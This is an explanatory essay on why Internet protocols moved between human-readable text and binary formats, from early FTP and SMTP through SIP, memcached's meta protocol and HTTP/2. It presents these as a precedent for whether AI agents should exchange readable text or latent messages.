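# Human-readable and binary protocols as a precedent for messages between AI agents

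## What makes a message human-readable or binary?

Programs work together by exchanging messages, as when a browser asks a server for a page. A communication protocol sets the rules for the exchange, including the form the messages take. In a text format, the bytes of a message are printable characters that a person can read without a special decoder. In a binary format, the bytes directly represent numbers, lengths and codes, so a person needs a decoder to read them. HTTP/1.1, the long-standing version of the protocol that carries web pages, uses text, as does JSON, a notation for records that many web services exchange. HTTP/2, the successor to HTTP/1.1, uses binary, as does Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data. Engineers have argued about the choice for decades, mostly over how much extra work machines should do for people's convenience.

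An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, including sending messages to other programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and for each token it computes internal lists of numbers called hidden states. Agents mostly send each other text, which leaves a trace that people can use for auditing and debugging, as Liu points out in *Beyond tokens* (2026). They could instead send latent messages, made of hidden states or other internal values, as they do in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025). *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) compares agent protocols to Internet protocols, describing both as rules for the format, order and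 meaning of messages. The comparison is also useful in practice, because protocol engineers have replaced readable messages with more efficient ones before and recorded the results.

### Bytes, characters and frames

Every message is a sequence of bytes. A byte is eight bits, which allows 256 values, and engineers usually write it as two hexadecimal digits (base sixteen, with a to f for ten to fifteen), so 41 is 65 and ff is 255. A character encoding assigns characters to bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, 41 is a capital A and 31 is the digit 1. A text format allows only bytes that encode characters, while a binary format allows any bytes. In a binary message, 41 may be the letter A, the number 65, or part of something longer.

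JSON shows how strict the restriction to text is. In *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, Bray (2017) defines a number as a run of decimal digits with an optional sign, fraction and exponent. The value "true" is written as those four letters. Field names go in quotation marks, and JSON exchanged with outside systems must use UTF-8. A photograph can't be included directly, because most of its bytes don't form readable text. The sender has to convert it to letters and digits first, which makes it larger.

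Serialization turns data in a program's memory into bytes for sending or storage, and deserialization does the reverse. *A Hardware Accelerator for Protocol Buffers* (Karandikar, Leary and colleagues, 2021) explains why programs can't just copy out their memory instead: the receiver has no access to the sender's memory and may be written in a different programming language. For example, a program may store a name in one place and keep only its address in the record, and that address is useless on another machine. The exact bytes that travel between the two programs are called the wire format, and neither program has to store its data that way.

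Bytes arrive in a continuous stream, so the receiver also needs rules for finding where each message begins and ends. These rules are called framing. *On the Design of Application Protocols* (Rose, 2001) describes the common methods. SMTP, which carries email, ends a message with a line containing a single dot. If a line in the message itself starts with a dot, the sender adds another so that the line can't be mistaken for the end. HTTP gives the length of the body in a header. FTP, which transfers files, opens a new connection for each message. Marking the end with a dot lets the sender start before the whole message exists, but both sides must scan every line. Rose reports that counting bytes takes far fewer processor cycles. HTTP/1.1 counts bytes but has plain-text headers, so counting doesn't require a binary format.

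### One record in two formats

Take a record with an identifier, a name and a flag that marks the person as active. In JSON, without spaces, it takes 37 bytes:

```
{"id":150,"name":"Ada","active":true}
```

To send the same record in Protocol Buffers, the programmers first write a schema, a shared description of a message's fields that gives their names, types and order or numbers. Here it is a short file with the ending .proto:

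```
message Person {
  int32 id = 1;
  string name = 2;
  bool active = 3;
}
```

The numbers after the equals signs are not values. They identify the fields, and they travel in place of the names, so a later change of name leaves the wire format alone. With this schema the record takes 10 bytes:

```
08 96 01 12 03 41 64 61 18 01
```

| Bytes | Role | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 08 | key | field 1, wire type 0: a variable-length integer follows |
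| 96 01 | value | 150 |
| 12 | key | field 2, wire type 2: a length follows, then that many bytes |
| 03 | length | three bytes |
| 41 64 61 | value | A, d, a |
| 18 | key | field 3, wire type 0: a variable-length integer follows |
| 01 | value | 1, which means true |

Each key combines a field number with a three-bit wire type, a code for how to find the end of the value. According to the official specification, Protocol Buffers' *Encoding*, the field number is shifted three bits to the left, which multiplies it by eight, and the wire type fills the lowest three bits. Field 1 with type 0 gives 8. Field 2 with type 2 gives 18, or 12 in hexadecimal, and field 3 with type 0 gives 24, or 18 in hexadecimal. Because the wire type determines where a value ends, an old program can skip a new field that its copy of the schema lacks.

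The number 150 takes two bytes as a variable-length integer, or varint. The top bit of each byte is 1 if another byte of the number follows and 0 if not. The other seven bits carry the number, lowest part first. In binary, 150 is 10010110, which is one digit too long for seven bits. The encoder takes the lowest seven digits, 0010110, and puts a 1 in front, which gives 10010110, or 96 in hexadecimal. The leftover 1 goes into a second byte with a top bit of 0, which gives 00000001, or 01. The decoder drops the top bits and adds 22 from the first byte to 1 × 128 from the second, which makes 150. The first byte looks the same as 150 in ordinary binary because the continuation bit replaces an eighth digit that was also 1. This happens only for numbers from 128 to 255; 300, for example, is encoded as ac 02. Numbers below 128 need one byte, and the largest 64-bit numbers need ten.

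The three bytes of "Ada" are the same in both formats, but JSON puts quotation marks around them and Protocol Buffers puts a length in front of them. The length serves as framing inside the message. Karandikar and colleagues note that a Protocol Buffers decoder has to work from left to right because it can't locate a field until it has found the size of the one before.

Nothing in the ten bytes marks the end of the record, whereas JSON has a closing brace. A Protocol Buffers parser keeps reading as long as there are more bytes, and if a field appears again, it keeps the later value. Two people's records placed end to end would therefore decode without error as one person with the second person's details, provided the second record fills in all three fields. Protocol Buffers' *Techniques*, a companion to the specification, recommends writing each message's size before it as the simplest fix.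 For this record, that adds one byte, 0a, at the front.

### The same bytes without the schema

Suppose someone captures the ten bytes and has no .proto file. The keys and the length still work, so a decoder can split the message into fields and print something like this:

```
1: 150
2: "Ada"
3: 1
```

The message never contained the names "id", "name" and "active". The wire type alone doesn't determine each field's exact type either. Wire type 0 covers ordinary integers, true-or-false values, enumerations (numbered choices from a fixed list) and signed integers encoded with ZigZag, which sends a positive number *p* as 2*p* and a negative number *n* as 2|*n*| − 1 so that small negative numbers stay short. Under ZigZag, the 150 in the message would mean 75. The final 1 could be "true", the ordinary integer 1, the list entry numbered 1, or −1 under ZigZag.

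Even "Ada" is a guess, because wire type 2 covers text, raw data, nested messages and packed lists of numbers. The bytes 41 64 61 could also be a list of the varints 65, 100 and 97, or any three bytes of raw data, such as the red, green and blue values of a dull teal. They can't be a nested message, because 41 read as a key would mean field 8 with wire type 1, which requires eight more bytes, and only two are left. In *Packed field with protoscope*, Pangratie (2025) asked the Protocol Buffers mailing list why a decoder had returned a packed list of numbers as raw bytes. Em Rauch replied that the two have the same representation on the wire and that a decoder without a schema has to guess.

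Without a schema, a decoder has to guess what some bytes mean, and a wrong guess can look like real data. *Protobuf Tip #7* (2025), by the programmer who first wrote the decoder protoscope, runs protoscope without a schema on an encoded shopping cart. The item "vacuum cleaner" comes out as text, but "hepa filter, 2 pack" comes out as a nested message in which field 13 equals 101 and field 14 equals 97. This happens because the byte for the letter h is also a valid key for field 13, and the byte for the e after it is a valid value. With the schema, protoscope prints every field name and shows "hepa filter, 2 pack" as text.

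The Ada record comes back just as completely, as id 150, name Ada and active true. The encoding leaves part of the record's description in a separate schema file, and anyone with both can recover the full record. With the wrong schema, such as one that declares the identifier as a ZigZag integer, the same ten bytes decode without an error but give an id of 75.

Engineers call a message self-describing if it carries its own field names, so that a reader can understand it without a separate schema. The JSON record is self-describing and the ten-byte binary version isn't. Text can also lack field names, as in the line `150,Ada,true`, which is twelve bytes long. Since that is only two bytes longer than the binary version, most of the gap between 37 and 10 bytes in this record comes from names and punctuation rather than from the use of text. A record full of long strings would show a much smaller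 gap. A binary message can also carry its schema. According to Protocol Buffers' guidance, which shows how to pack the two together, the library doesn't include this feature because Google has never had a use for it internally. That makes sense within one company, where the programs at both ends can use the same .proto files, but an outsider may not have those files.

### Readable by whom, and with what?

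Readability therefore depends on more than the bytes. The World Wide Web Consortium's *xbc properties*, which compares desirable properties of text and binary formats for XML documents, considers a format readable to the extent that a person can understand and change it without its specification or software built for it. The reason is that someone debugging on an unfamiliar machine probably has a text editor but may not have the right parser.

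A text editor is a decoder too. The JSON record is stored on disk as bytes beginning 7b 22 69 64 22, which hardly anyone could read. Text is easier to inspect because practically every computer comes with a program that turns those bytes into letters. If the JSON is compressed, another tool has to decompress it before the editor can show readable text.

Readability also depends on what the reader already knows. W3C calls a code a "magic value" if it was assigned arbitrarily and only an outside reference can explain it, such as 73 and 29 for two character encodings that the format could have identified by name. JSON doesn't prevent this. The record `{"a":150,"b":"Ada","c":1}` opens in any editor, but someone who doesn't know the format understands about as little of it as of a binary message decoded without a schema. Good names help but can still be ambiguous. For example, `"active":true`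 could mean that Ada has paid, has logged in this month or merely still has an account.

It also matters why someone is reading the messages. Debuggability is how easily a developer can find a fault by looking at them, and inspectability is how easily someone else can establish what a program sent and what it meant. Much of the traditional case for text concerns debugging. In Columbia University's *Textual vs. Binary Protocols*, which he drew up from a mailing-list discussion, the network researcher Henning Schulzrinne observes that a developer can connect to a mail or web server with telnet, a bare terminal program, and type in a request by hand. He adds that one wrong length in a binary message usually makes the whole message unintelligible. Changing 03 to 04 in the Ada record, for example, makes the decoder take the 18 as a fourth character of the name and then read 01 as the key to an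 eight-byte value that isn't there. "Usually" may slightly overstate the problem for nested messages. In *Protobuf Tip #7*, a flipped bit inside one item of the cart turned that item into raw bytes, but protoscope still decoded the others because the length around the damaged item was intact.

Trammell and Kuehlewind (2019), in *The Wire Image of a Network Protocol*, an Internet Architecture Board document, define the wire image as what an entity outside a communication can observe of it, and note that each observer may see a slightly different one. The developers of a service that sends the Ada record have the schema, so they need only one decoding step to read the binary format. An auditor who has captured the same ten bytes has only numbered fields and some guesses about what they mean. If the company then hands over a schema, the auditor still needs reason to believe that the programs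 used it, because one word in that file determines whether a value decodes as 150 or 75. Even text can be unreadable to an outsider. When two programs encrypt their JSON in transit, their developers can still print every message at either end, but an observer on the network between them sees mostly the packets' sizes and timing.

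## Why were so many Internet protocols written in text?

Many early Internet protocols used text because people typed them by hand. In the early 1970s a network user usually sat at a teletype, a keyboard with a printer instead of a screen, and telnet carried the keystrokes to a remote computer. *Where text protocols came from, and why they’re not going anywhere* (2021), an article from APNIC, the Internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, quotes a 1971 specification that describes telnet as a "virtual teletype". With telnet in place, the designers of a new service could define a few words for users to type and a few replies to print. Text also made sense because lines were unreliable, much of the equipment could carry little besides letters, digits and punctuation, and most of what people sent was writing. The packets underneath were binary from the start, as APNIC points out,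 and so were the messages that routers exchange about routes.

### Commands that a person could type

FTP, the file transfer protocol, was closer to binary at first, and its designers wrote down why they changed it. *A File Transfer Protocol* (Bhushan, 1971) describes the first version, in which every message started with nine bytes of description. Three bytes were codes for the kind of message and data, and another three gave the length of the data in bits, as a binary number. The codes were mostly printable, such as R for "retrieve" and S for "store". But to request a file called "notes", a person at a terminal would have had to calculate that the name takes 40 bits and enter that number as three raw bytes. Bhushan expected a program to do this for the user.

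Some users had no such program because they reached the ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, through small machines called TIPs, which did little more than connect terminals to the network. In *Another Look At Data And File Transfer Protocols*, Bhushan (1972) therefore proposed replacing the numeric codes with printable commands, so that these users could connect to a file server and type the commands themselves. The operators of the Datacomputer, a large shared data store, wanted the same change because they planned to control it with a text language. Bhushan accepted that servers would become more complex, but expected the server and user sides combined to become simpler.

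According to Bhushan's *Data and File Transfer Workshop Notes* (1972), twenty people who met at MIT that April agreed on printable commands "so that they are directly usable by a user at a terminal", while still optimizing the exchange for programs. The specification that followed in July, Bhushan's *The File Transfer Protocol* (1972), likewise lets a person use FTP directly but is designed mainly for use by programs.

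The group also knew that processing text could be slow. Bhushan had found that most telnet programs that examined each incoming character received only 200 to 2,000 bits a second, about a tenth of what the underlying network software could handle. So the workshop had FTP send readable commands on one connection and files on another, where the two computers could agree on a byte size and send raw data instead of text. Email didn't separate the two, and APNIC estimates that converting an attachment to printable characters still adds about a third to its size.

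SMTP, the email protocol, works with typed commands too. A person who connects telnet to port 25 of a mail server can send a message by hand. This session is adapted from one that APNIC prints:

| Typed at the terminal | Reply from the server |
|---|---|
| (connection opens) | `220 mail.example.net ready` |
| `HELO example.com` | `250 Hello example.com` |
| `MAIL FROM:<ada@example.com>` | `250 Sender ok` |
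| `RCPT TO:<bob@example.net>` | `250 Recipient ok` |
| `DATA` | `354 Enter mail, end with a dot` |
| `Subject: Lunch`, an empty line, `At noon?`, then a dot on its own line | `250 Message accepted` |
| `QUIT` | `221 Closing connection` |

When mail fails to arrive, an engineer can go through these steps and see which one the server rejects. The mail program normally sends the same commands, so the test follows the same path.

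### One reply for a program and a person

*Revised FTP Reply Codes* (Postel, 1974) defines each reply as a number for programs followed by a sentence for people. A program can ignore the sentence or pass it on to the user. Server operators may word the sentence as they like, but they may not invent new numbers for slightly different situations.

A first digit of 1 means the action has started and another reply will follow, 2 means it has succeeded, and 3 means the server needs something more, as when it answers DATA with 354 and waits for the message. A 4 means a temporary failure worth retrying, and a 5 means a failure that will probably recur if the client repeats the request. A very simple client can decide what to do from the first digit alone. The second digit identifies the area, such as syntax, connections or login, and the third identifies the exact case. The web uses the same kind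 of code, as in "404 Not Found".

Rose credits SMTP in 1981 with the first formal scheme for replies that combine a code with a sentence, although FTP had it seven years earlier. Rose also reports two complaints that engineers never resolved. The code signals both the outcome of a command and a change in the state of the conversation, and the reply doesn't indicate whether the sentence is meant for the end user, the administrator or the programmer. The sentence is also useful only to people who read English, so some later protocols let the client choose a language.

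Nothing forces the numeric code and the text to agree, either. Postel's list gives a busy file as an example under 550, a permanent failure, and a missing file under 450, a temporary one. This looks backwards by the document's own rule of thumb, and FTP's 1985 specification has the examples the other way round. A person who read "file busy" would try again in a minute, while a program that followed the initial 5 would give up. The text is a reliable guide to what the program will do only if somebody has checked it against the code.

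### The case for text

When Rose and others set out the general case for text in the 1990s and early 2000s, few users still typed protocol commands for everyday work. By then, the argument was mainly about how text helped the people who wrote and maintained the software.

Designers chose text largely because of the tools available. According to the list that Schulzrinne keeps at Columbia University, the scripting languages of the time handled text well and bit-shifting badly. ASN.1, the standard notation for describing binary messages in telecommunications, needed a compiler, and no free one could produce its most compact encoding. Rose made a similar argument for XML, a text format that puts a named tag before and after each item. XML was bulky, but many developers knew it and had software for it, and the work of recreating that "social infrastructure" would outweigh any savings from a compact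 format.

The same reasoning could also justify keeping a binary format. Rose recalls that the group behind SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, kept ASN.1 because it didn't want to spend three years explaining an alternative to developers, although nobody thought ASN.1 was the most efficient option or the easiest to explain. So the argument about tools supports whatever format developers already use, which on the Internet was usually text.

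Another argument was that text is easier to extend. Raymond (2003), in *The Art of UNIX Programming*, cites Internet addresses, which had 32 bits in version 4 of the Internet Protocol and could only grow through a major redesign. In a text format, the sender can write a longer number. Raymond also repeats a legend that early airline reservation systems stored the number of passengers in one byte, which can't hold a number above 255, and had trouble when the Boeing 747 arrived. Schulzrinne adds that two groups extending a protocol independently are less likely to choose the same name than the same next free number. Rose admits that mail-style headers could be much more compact if designers limited the permitted names and values, but considers room for new ones more important.

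This is a good argument against fixed-width fields and badly planned numbering, but not against binary formats in general. Protocol Buffers, for example, leaves room for larger numbers and new fields. Raymond praises PNG, a binary image format, for the same quality. Software can tell from the case of the first letter in each block's name whether it can safely ignore that block. X, the system that draws windows on Unix screens, had no such provision, and Jim Gettys, one of its designers, concedes in Raymond's book that the protocol needed more structure for ignoring trivial extensions.

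Christian Huitema, another network engineer, added two practical points to the Columbia list. A program that sends nearly identical messages in text can store one as a string and insert only the part that changes, such as a port number, but in ASN.1's basic encoding, a new value of a different length changes the length field of everything that encloses it. A program that needs one parameter can also find the right line in a text message, whereas a decoder from an ASN.1 compiler usually unpacks the whole message into memory first. Text therefore wasn't always slower for machines, at least when they needed only a small part of each message.

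Raymond also doubts that binary saves much space. *The Importance of Being Textual*, a section of the book, uses the example of the Unix password file, which has one line of text per user with colons between the fields. Packing the file's numbers and passwords into binary would save about 8% on the example lines, even on assumptions that favour binary. The text format lets administrators open the file in any editor and search it with ordinary tools. Raymond advises against designing complex binary protocols and suggests compressing the text if size is a concern.

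The same section quotes Henry Spencer, a Unix programmer, on the typesetting program troff. One version read its device descriptions from a binary file, supposedly for speed, and a somewhat unportable program generated that file from a text description. When Spencer had to move troff to a new machine quickly, he removed the binary file and had troff read the text directly. He reports that careful code made the loss of speed negligible, but he gives no timings. The password file and the device description are easy cases for text because both are small and rarely read, so they are weak evidence about a server that handles thousands of messages a second.

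### Where engineers chose binary from the start

Gettys describes the X Window System, where text would be much harder to justify. The smallest X request takes 4 bytes, while the smallest HTTP request takes about 100. A computer could carry out an X request in roughly 100 instructions, while a developer of the Apache web server once boasted of getting a web request down to 7,000. The two requests do different work, so text doesn't explain the whole gap, but overhead matters more in X because a program that redraws a screen can send many small requests. Raymond accepts binary for cases like this and for large images, and regards most other demands for it as premature optimization.

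The Columbia list makes a slightly stronger case for binary protocols. It includes the savings in space, which shrink when messages are mostly text, and the difficulty of representing nested data in text headers. Mail-style headers work well for a name, a value and perhaps some parameters, but become ugly with deeper nesting.

DNS, which looks up the numerical address for a name such as example.com, was binary from the beginning. Rose explains that most lookups consist of one question and one answer, each of which fits in a single packet, so the two computers can avoid the delay of setting up a connection. The original DNS standard limited such a message to 512 bytes, so including field names would have left less room for the answer. A person also rarely has reason to write a lookup by hand, since a small program can do it from the name alone.

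NFS, which lets a computer use a disk on another machine, had to be fast for a different reason. A program may read from a disk thousands of times in a few seconds, so a delay that nobody would notice in an email adds up. Rose notes that on a well-configured local network, an NFS disk is almost indistinguishable from a local one. Sun built NFS in the 1980s on a binary format for calls between programs, and APNIC judges that a text version would have been extremely slow.

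Both protocols had narrow jobs and fairly stable fields, and their messages passed mostly between programs. Email and file transfer, by contrast, began with people at terminals and had to work across very different computers. The early choices therefore depended more on the task than on any general preference for text. Rose makes the same point in an aside, saying that someone designing a protocol for the network itself would make the trade-offs with "a razor with a different edge".

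### Internet telephony

In the late 1990s, two protocols for setting up calls over the Internet competed, the binary H.323 and the text-based SIP. H.323 came from the International Telecommunication Union, the telephone industry's standards body. It used ASN.1 with the packed encoding rules, which leave out almost everything the receiver can work out from the schema. For example, if the schema limits a number to values from 0 to 7, the number takes three bits. SIP came from the Internet's engineers and used lines of text in the style of email and HTTP.

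Schulzrinne reports on his page that setting up a standard H.323 call with NetMeeting, Microsoft's conferencing program, took about 1,000 bytes, not counting packet headers. A roughly equivalent SIP call took fewer, even though SIP wrote its field names out in full and H.323 used a packed encoding. SIP needed three messages: an invitation, an acceptance and an acknowledgement. H.323 calls of the period typically went through separate exchanges to start the call, compare what the two ends supported and open the audio channels. Packing each message more tightly doesn't reduce the number of messages a protocol requires. Schulzrinne concludes that a protocol's design often affects its size more than the encoding does.

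That is one informal measurement, and Schulzrinne was one of SIP's designers. The page gives no breakdown of the 1,000 bytes and no exact figure for SIP. But even without a precise ratio, if text were inherently much larger, a compact binary protocol should have come out smaller. The page also says that a SIP parser of about 30 kilobytes took 120 microseconds per request on a Sun workstation. At that rate the workstation could parse around 8,000 requests a second, so parsing would hardly have delayed a phone call.

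Huitema also saw H.323's encoding as an operational problem. The packed rules omit the type information that ASN.1's basic encoding includes, so two programs built from slightly different versions of the specification may be unable to decode each other's messages. Huitema cites the lengthy debugging that H.323 and two earlier ASN.1 protocols required. SIP later became the usual way to set up Internet calls, and mobile operators adopted it for voice calls over their data networks. SIP and H.323 also differed in many other ways, including their complexity and the institutions behind them, so the use of text can explain only part of SIP's success.

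### Binary XML

The argument for familiar tools was harder to defend for XML, which is unusually wordy. Rose and colleagues had made XML the default content for BXXP, a general framework for new protocols. They argued that it compresses well, though Rose stresses that the evidence was anecdotal. When a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force took over the design, it changed the default to plain bytes for efficiency. Rose remarks that people who care about efficiency probably wouldn't be using XML anyway.

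The World Wide Web Consortium tried to keep XML's structure and replace only its encoding. Its Efficient XML Interchange, a standard since 2011, treats a document as a series of events, such as the start of an element or the value of an attribute. A grammar determines which events can come next, and the encoder gives each possible event a short code. It sends repeated strings as positions in a table. If both ends have the schema, it doesn't have to send element names. This helps most with short, regular messages, which contain little repetition for an ordinary compressor to remove.

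No major browser reads the format, and many web services that wanted something lighter than XML moved to JSON, which is also text. Rose's argument about familiar tools probably explains much of this. Binary XML needs special software at both ends, while almost every web server could already compress ordinary XML. Electric cars do use the format to communicate with charging stations, under the ISO 15118 standard. These devices have limited computing power, and the manufacturers on both sides follow the same schema.

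### memcached's return to text

Memcached is a better test of efficiency. It keeps frequently used data in memory so that a website doesn't have to query its database each time. A client sends a key, and memcached returns the value stored under it. Busy sites do this hundreds of thousands of times a second, and people rarely look at the messages. In 2008 its developers added a binary protocol to the original text one. Some client programmers adopted it eagerly. Perham (2010), in *Dalli*, for example, announced a new Ruby client written around it.

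memcached's developers now advise against using its binary protocol. *Protocols* lists security problems, poor efficiency that kept large users away, limited features, an authentication system that rarely worked, and the difficulty of writing a client. In 2019 the developers introduced a text-based replacement, the meta protocol, which they describe as more efficient on the wire.

For small requests, counting bytes supports them. Every message in memcached's *Binary Protocol* begins with a 24-byte header. A request for the key "Hello" looks like this:

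| Bytes | Reading |
|---|---|
| 80 | a request |
| 00 | the command "get" |
| 00 05 | the key is five bytes long |
| four zero bytes | optional settings, none used |
| 00 00 00 05 | five bytes follow the header |
| twelve zero bytes | tag and version number |
| 48 65 6c 6c 6f | Hello |

Only three of the header's bytes aren't zero. Half of the header is space for a tag that matches replies to requests and for a version number, neither of which this request uses. In the meta protocol the same request is `mg Hello v`, where "mg" means "meta get" and "v" asks for the value. A client that also wants the item's version number and flags, a number that the application stores with it, adds a letter for each. If the stored value is "World", the messages have these sizes, including line endings:

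| Protocol | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, 2008 | 29 bytes | 33 bytes |
| Meta, value only | 12 bytes | 13 bytes |
| Meta, value with flags and version | 16 bytes | 28 bytes |

The last row uses the flags and version number from the binary specification's example. Decimal numbers take more space as they grow, so a high version number would make that text reply longer than the binary one. Keys that aren't printable also take more space because, according to memcached's *Meta Text Protocol*, clients have to convert them to letters and digits first. This turns the nine bytes of a short Japanese word into twelve.

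A better binary design could have avoided the waste. The 2008 protocol was large because its designers reserved space in every message for fields that few messages needed, whereas in text it is natural to leave such fields out. memcached's *ProtocolV3*, an old proposal that its author abandoned, would have made most of the header optional. The request for "Hello" would then have taken ten bytes, two fewer than in the meta protocol.

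Speed depended on details of the software too. In Jain's (2013) mailing-list thread, *Binary vs text protocol efficiency*, David Terei reported tests on a 12-core server. With one client machine, the server handled 933,000 requests a second in binary, about 22% more than the 767,000 it handled in text. With 30 client machines, both protocols reached 2.7 million, probably because something other than the protocol was limiting throughput. Another user measured gains of 25–33% from binary, and a third saw no noticeable difference in a real application where memcached wasn't the bottleneck.

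The text protocol in memcached was much faster than the binary one for requests that asked for many keys at once. Hong (2014), in *Multi-get implementation in binary protocol*, asked why the binary version seemed to need a separate request for each key. memcached's maintainer, who posts as dormando, replied that his tests had reached 16.2 million keys a second with text and only 4.6 million with binary. The server looked up all the keys before sending the text results together, but it sent each binary result as soon as it was ready. Sending results separately let clients start work sooner, but each one required its own call to the operating system, and the server spent nearly all its time on those calls. This software fault could have been fixed, but dormando had more urgent work, partly because almost everyone with more than 500,000 requests a second used text anyway. Hong had assumed that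 binary would always be faster because it is easier to parse, and decided to test both.

These tests used the old text protocol, and a later release, memcached 1.6, may have narrowed the gap. DevClass, a software news site, reported that 1.6 could batch its calls to the operating system automatically. The release also deprecated the binary protocol, though the developers promised to keep fixing it for years.

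The developers didn't give readability as a reason for the change, and the meta protocol isn't especially readable. A reply can begin `VA 2 t78 f1`, which means that a two-byte value follows, that it expires in 78 seconds and that its flags are 1. A person can type a request in telnet and see every character of the answer, but needs the manual to understand it. The binary protocol also included some text for human readers, since the server sends the words "Not found" after its numeric code for a missing key.

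Client programmers are now removing support for the binary protocol. The first version of Dalli without it came out on February 6, 2026 (RubyGems, *dalli 5.0.0*, 2026), more than fifteen years after Perham wrote the client to use it. Reads became about 7% faster in that version, but Debian's *CHANGELOG.md* for the package attributes the gain to a different change. The memcached documentation describes the meta protocol as having every feature of the binary one, but the new version of Dalli doesn't support authentication, so sites that rely on it have to stay on the old version.

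## Why did HTTP move to a binary format?

memcached's developers tried a binary protocol and went back to text. The web's engineers made the same first move with HTTP and mostly stayed there, so most web requests now travel in binary. They wanted pages to load faster, and much of the delay came from the way HTTP/1.1 used connections, which had little to do with whether a person could read its headers.

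### What slowed HTTP/1.1

A web page usually consists of dozens of files, including images, scripts and style sheets. *How Speedy is SPDY?* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2014) reports a median of 30 files on the home pages of 200 popular sites. HTTP/1.1 delivers only one response at a time on each connection, so if a browser asks for a large photograph and then a small style sheet, the style sheet has to wait for the whole photograph. A feature called pipelining let the browser send the second request before the photograph had arrived, but the server still had to answer in order. This delay is called head-of-line blocking.

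Browsers got around HTTP/1's limit of one response at a time per connection by opening up to six connections to each site. Each new connection takes at least one round trip before the browser can send a request. It also starts slowly, because TCP, the protocol that delivers the bytes in order, sends only a little data until acknowledgements come back. Patrick McManus of Mozilla, quoted on hpbn.co, the site of a book on browser performance, reported that 74% of Firefox's active HTTP/1 connections carried just one request and its response. Site owners added their own workarounds, such as joining many small images into one file.

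Repeated headers caused further delay. An HTTP server doesn't have to remember earlier requests, so the browser sends its name and version, its preferred languages and the site's cookies with every request. Daniel Stenberg, who wrote the download tool curl, explains in *http2 explained* that some requests grew larger than the amount TCP sends at the start of a connection. The browser then had to wait a round trip before it could send the rest.

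In 2009 Google announced SPDY, an experimental protocol meant to halve page load times without changing the pages. *The Effect of Network and Infrastructural Variables on SPDY's Performance* (2014) describes it as keeping HTTP's meaning and changing only how data is written to the network. By 2012 Chrome, Firefox and Opera supported SPDY, and so did Google, Twitter and Facebook. The Internet Engineering Task Force's HTTP working group made it the starting point for HTTP/2, which became a standard in May 2015. Chrome's developers planned to remove SPDY in early 2016.

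### Frames and streams

HTTP/2 cuts every message into frames, and each frame starts with a nine-byte header. This frame asks for the home page of example.com:

```
00 00 10 01 05 00 00 00 01
82 87 84 41 0b 65 78 61 6d 70 6c 65 2e 63 6f 6d
```

| Bytes | Role | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 00 00 10 | length | 16 bytes follow the frame header |
| 01 | type | HEADERS |
| 05 | flags | 4 (the headers are complete) plus 1 (no body follows) |
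| 00 00 00 01 | one reserved bit, then the stream number | stream 1 |
| 82 | header | entry 2 in a table: `:method: GET` |
| 87 | header | entry 7: `:scheme: https` |
| 84 | header | entry 4: `:path: /` |
| 41 | header | the name from entry 1, `:authority`, with a new value to remember |
| 0b | length | 11 bytes |
| 65 to 6d | value | example.com |

The frame takes 25 bytes. The shortest equivalent in HTTP/1.1, `GET / HTTP/1.1` followed by `Host: example.com` and an empty line, takes 37.

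Stream numbers let the server send the style sheet before it has finished sending the photograph. Each request and its response form a stream, so the server can send part of the photograph on stream 1, the style sheet on stream 3, and then more of the photograph. The browser sorts the frames by stream number. A frame can hold at most 16,384 bytes unless the browser allows more, so the style sheet doesn't have to wait long. When a user leaves the page, the browser can also cancel a single stream by sending a short frame, whereas in HTTP/1.1 it usually had to close the connection.

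These changes affect how a message is sent but change almost nothing about what it means. http.dev's *HTTP/2* notes that methods, status codes and header fields remain the same. Existing web applications run unmodified. HTTP/2 splits the old first line into fields that begin with a colon, and `:authority` replaces `Host`. It also drops the phrase after the status code, so "404 Not Found" becomes `:status: 404`. The client still opens the connection with 24 bytes of text, starting with `PRI * HTTP/2.0`, so that a server that supports only HTTP/1.1 will reject it cleanly.

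### Headers that depend on earlier headers

Suppose the browser asks for the same page again on the same connection:

```
00 00 04 01 05 00 00 00 03
82 87 84 be
```

The request has shrunk to 13 bytes and no longer contains the site's name. HPACK, HTTP/2's compression scheme for headers, numbers common headers from 1 to 61 in a table that is part of the standard. Numbers from 62 onwards refer to headers that this connection has already carried, newest first. The byte `be` stands for entry 62, which is `:authority: example.com` because the first request added it. If the browser had added another header after that, `example.com` would have moved to 63 and `be` would refer to the new header.

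Someone who captures only the second request can tell that it is a GET for the path `/`, but not for which site, even with the full specification. The site was named in earlier traffic, which perhaps nobody recorded. The ten-byte Protocol Buffers record was also unclear without its schema, but an investigator could ask the company for the schema months later. Every HTTP/1.1 request, by contrast, carries all its headers.

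The programs at each end also need the connection's history to decode headers. *RFC 9113*, the current HTTP/2 standard, requires a receiver to decompress every block of headers, even for a request it is about to discard, because the block may change the table used to decode later ones. If decompression fails, the receiver must close the whole connection.

Ordinary compression would have been simpler, and SPDY used it at first, but it leaked secrets. In an attack called CRIME, the attacker got a victim's browser to send requests containing guesses at a cookie, then measured the size of the encrypted requests. A correct guess repeated part of the real cookie and so compressed better, which let the attacker work out the cookie one character at a time. HPACK matches only complete header values, so an attacker has to guess the whole cookie at once. HPACK can also encode text with a Huffman code,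 which uses fewer bits for common characters and would make the name example.com unreadable in the first request as well.

### The argument of January 2013

On 20 January 2013, while the working group was still writing early drafts, someone named Pablo asked on its mailing list that HTTP 2.0 use only plain text. Pablo had just read a SPDY specification and objected that binary data would make the headers very difficult to "see". Chan (2013), in *The use of binary data in any part of HTTP 2.0*, recommended that anyone who wanted a text version use a utility to generate one.

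Willy Tarreau, who develops the load balancer HAProxy, loved reading HTTP in network traces but suspected that people read only about one request in a billion. That was too few to justify a protocol that was ambiguous, complex and sometimes insecure to parse. Tarreau had also tried to find a text-based design and concluded that it was "a dead end". The difficult work, which didn't involve people, was sending requests quickly over connections with long delays and processing them quickly on load balancers and caches.

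Tarreau's one-in-a-billion ratio was a guess, and it sounds more extreme than it is. Cloudflare (2025), which handles traffic for millions of websites, reported a peak of more than 129 million HTTP requests a second. At that rate, one in a billion is one every eight seconds, or about 11,000 a day at a single company. People also tend to read the requests that went wrong, and reading one may explain a fault that affects millions of others. The ratio is therefore a good argument against making every request much less efficient for the sake of human readers, but it doesn't show that their needs are unimportant. How much those needs matter depends on how hard it is to decode a request when somebody has to read it.

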